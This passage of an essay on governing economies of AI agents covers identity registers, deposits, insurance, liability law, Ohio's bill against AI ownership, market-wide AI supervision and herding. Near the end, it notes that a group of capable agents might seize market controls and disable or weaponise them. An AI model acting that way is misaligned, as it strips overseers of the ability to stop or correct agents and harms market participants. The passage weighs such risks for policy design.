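The existing public register, ERC-8004, gives agents identities but doesn't verify who owns them. Each entry is a token that its owner can transfer, as Xiong and colleagues explain, so a fraudster can buy an agent with a good record instead of earning that record. Expelling a dishonest agent may also achieve little, because its owner may have many more. On Ethereum, the top 1 per cent of wallets own 58.5 per cent of the registered agents.

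Verifying owners would make these tricks harder, but a fraudster whose company loses its licence to trade can set up another. Checks on people are harder to evade. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes systems that scan people's irises, or ask others to vouch for them, to confirm that each account belongs to a different person. Even then, one person can rent their identity to another.

A directory that records every deal could also reveal the furniture maker's suppliers and budget to its competitors. The paper proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could use one to show that it can afford an order without disclosing how much money it has. Investigators would still need a way to identify the agent's owner after a fraud, and whoever had that power could misuse it.

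Deposits can work even when an owner is hard to find. An agent would have to hand over money before taking on a high-risk task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or to an insurance pool.

To deter fraud, the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the possible gain. If a selling agent could steal $6,000 and the overseer catches half of all frauds, the deposit has to be more than $12,000. If one deposit covers ten such sales at once, it has to be more than $60,000 even when detection is certain. If the overseer wrongly condemns one honest task in 1,000, a $12,000 deposit would also cost honest sellers an average of $12 a task, and a small firm may not have $12,000 to lock away.

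ERC-8004 includes a design for a register of independent checks on agents' work. Some of the checkers would risk a deposit. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the register on the main blockchains by May 2026, so there is no record yet of whether such deposits change how agents behave.

### Insurance and liability

Compulsory insurance would pay victims when an agent's owner can't, and insurers could refuse owners with poor controls. Insurance works well when accidents are independent. If a thousand firms each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of losing $16,000, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $160,000, which is $160 per firm.

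If the danger is instead one faulty update that would hit all thousand firms, the average yearly loss is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay $16 million at once. If holding that reserve costs 10 per cent a year, the premium rises to about $1,760 per firm. A government could promise to cover the largest losses, as several do for terrorism, but taxpayers would then bear part of the risk that firms create by sharing a model.

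Both papers by Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law for their approach to liability. When employees cause harm together, a victim can sue the company without proving which of them was at fault, and *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends treating a coordinated group of agents in a similar way. This suits a fixed team of agents working under one contract, but it suits a market poorly. A thousand agents that push up the price of oak for ten minutes have no common assets, managers or address, so a court would still have to divide the damages among their owners.

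Even a single agent involves several companies. According to Reed and colleagues, who examined British and EU regulation, the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the customer knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. They would keep the customer primarily responsible and extend some duties to suppliers.

They also identify a perverse incentive. A firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence that it knew about a fault, while a firm that barely monitors its agent can plausibly claim it didn't know. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating missing records as a breach in themselves.

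### Bills against AI ownership

Some American legislators want to bar AI systems from owning property so that a person or company is always responsible. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent AI systems from owning any property, including bank accounts and digital assets, and from serving as company directors or managers. It would attribute any assets an AI system managed to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The owner or user would be responsible for harm, and owners would have to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to blame the human and "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*.

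The bill has not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. A year later, eight AI bills were in the same committee, and Ohio was unlikely to pass major AI rules before the end of 2026, according to Ford (2026) in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. If the bill doesn't pass before the two-year session ends, it will lapse, and a legislator would have to reintroduce it.

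Other states have gone further with laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee. Both articles present such laws as premature. A Kentucky legislator plans a bill that would stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

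An ownership ban would change little for the furniture maker, which already owns the money its agent spends. It also wouldn't stop agents from controlling resources, because a private key works regardless of legal ownership. Idaho's law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, doesn't change the legal status of existing companies, so people could still let an agent run one. Ohio's bill would stop companies from formally appointing an AI manager, which Delaware's draft law would allow, but a human director could still sign whatever an agent proposed.

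A ban also helps least when an agent's owner is dead or anonymous, since a court can attribute assets to a responsible person only if it can find one. The Ohio bill does address owners who hide behind a company with too little money to pay for harm. A victim could pursue the parent company, for example by showing that someone deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying, though that intent could be hard to prove.

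### Watching the whole market

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of supervision. AI overseers monitor trading in real time and flag anything suspicious. A second automated system can freeze an account or payment while it gathers evidence, and human experts decide the most difficult or serious cases.

Suppose agents make a million transactions a day, the overseers flag 0.1 per cent of them, and the second tier settles 95 per cent of those. The experts then receive 50 cases a day, and if each takes half an hour, about three people can do the work. In a crisis, the overseers might flag 10 per cent of transactions. The experts would then receive 5,000 cases a day, which would take more than 300 people. A team sized for ordinary days would be overwhelmed, and honest firms might be unable to pay their suppliers until an expert reviewed their cases.

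Existing regulators are poorly prepared for this kind of supervision. They mostly review a firm's actions after the event, using information the firm provides, and Reed and colleagues argue that regulators will need to watch AI systems while the systems are running. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the authority build its own AI-based supervisory system that could spot patterns across firms. A committee of British MPs has asked for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

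Even if regulators collect the data, they may lack the expertise to interpret it. Reed and colleagues suggest that only the staff of major AI providers may have that expertise, and that regulation might require the providers to do the analysis. Those companies would then be assessing the risks of their own products. The gap in oversight is wider outside finance. Furniture makers, for example, have no regulator responsible for keeping the timber market stable.

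Until better measures exist, Reed and colleagues would judge an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a human in the same situation. This test is workable for one agent, but a thousand agents could each pass it and still all fail on the same day. A standard for a population therefore also has to measure how often its members fail together.

### Is correlated behaviour new?

Reed and colleagues count correlated behaviour among the new risks from agents. They expect agents with similar models and training data to converge on the same strategies without any agreement between their owners. They write that, by contrast, "Correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional", and that competition and the law deter it.

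Price-fixers generally intend the outcome they produce together, but a group can also cause harm that few of its members intend. When a rumour sends savers to withdraw their money from a bank, each is trying to protect their own savings, and few want a bank run.

In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a model of how a crowd can form without anyone intending it. People choose in turn between, say, two restaurants. Each person has a private hint about which is better and can see what earlier people chose. Once one restaurant is two customers ahead, the next person does best to ignore their own hint and follow the others. If each hint is right 60 per cent of the time, and people trust their own hint when the evidence is balanced, the crowd settles on the worse restaurant about 31 per cent of the time.

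People can also act alike without watching one another. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used similar trading strategies lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo, who studied the episode, thought the likely cause was that one or more funds had sold their holdings quickly, which moved prices against all the others. The funds' strategies were similar even though they were competitors, because they were all looking for the same profitable patterns.

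Regulators have some experience with unintended correlation. Stress tests and capital requirements exist partly because banks run by people can fail together. Agents may herd faster than people. Reed and colleagues also expect them to herd more strongly, but trading experiments so far have given conflicting results on whether they do.

### Who controls the controls

A central directory, a market-wide monitor and a circuit breaker all give somebody the power to stop thousands of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that powerful people, or a group of capable agents, might take over these controls and disable them or use them as weapons.

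A mistake could do similar damage. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. The software was meant to protect those computers, and the fault caused so much disruption because so many organisations had installed it. If every market used the same AI overseer, a single fault in it could disrupt them all at once.

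Requiring several authorities to agree on an intervention makes capture harder but slows the response. If any one of five authorities can halt the market, an attacker needs to compromise only one to stop all trade. If three have to agree, the attacker must compromise three, but a legitimate halt also needs three approvals, possibly at night and while the number of affected agents doubles every minute. A middle option would be to let any authority impose a ten-minute pause and to require three for a longer halt or the seizure of a deposit. The rules would also have to limit how often one authority could pause the market, since an attacker could otherwise keep it closed with repeated pauses.
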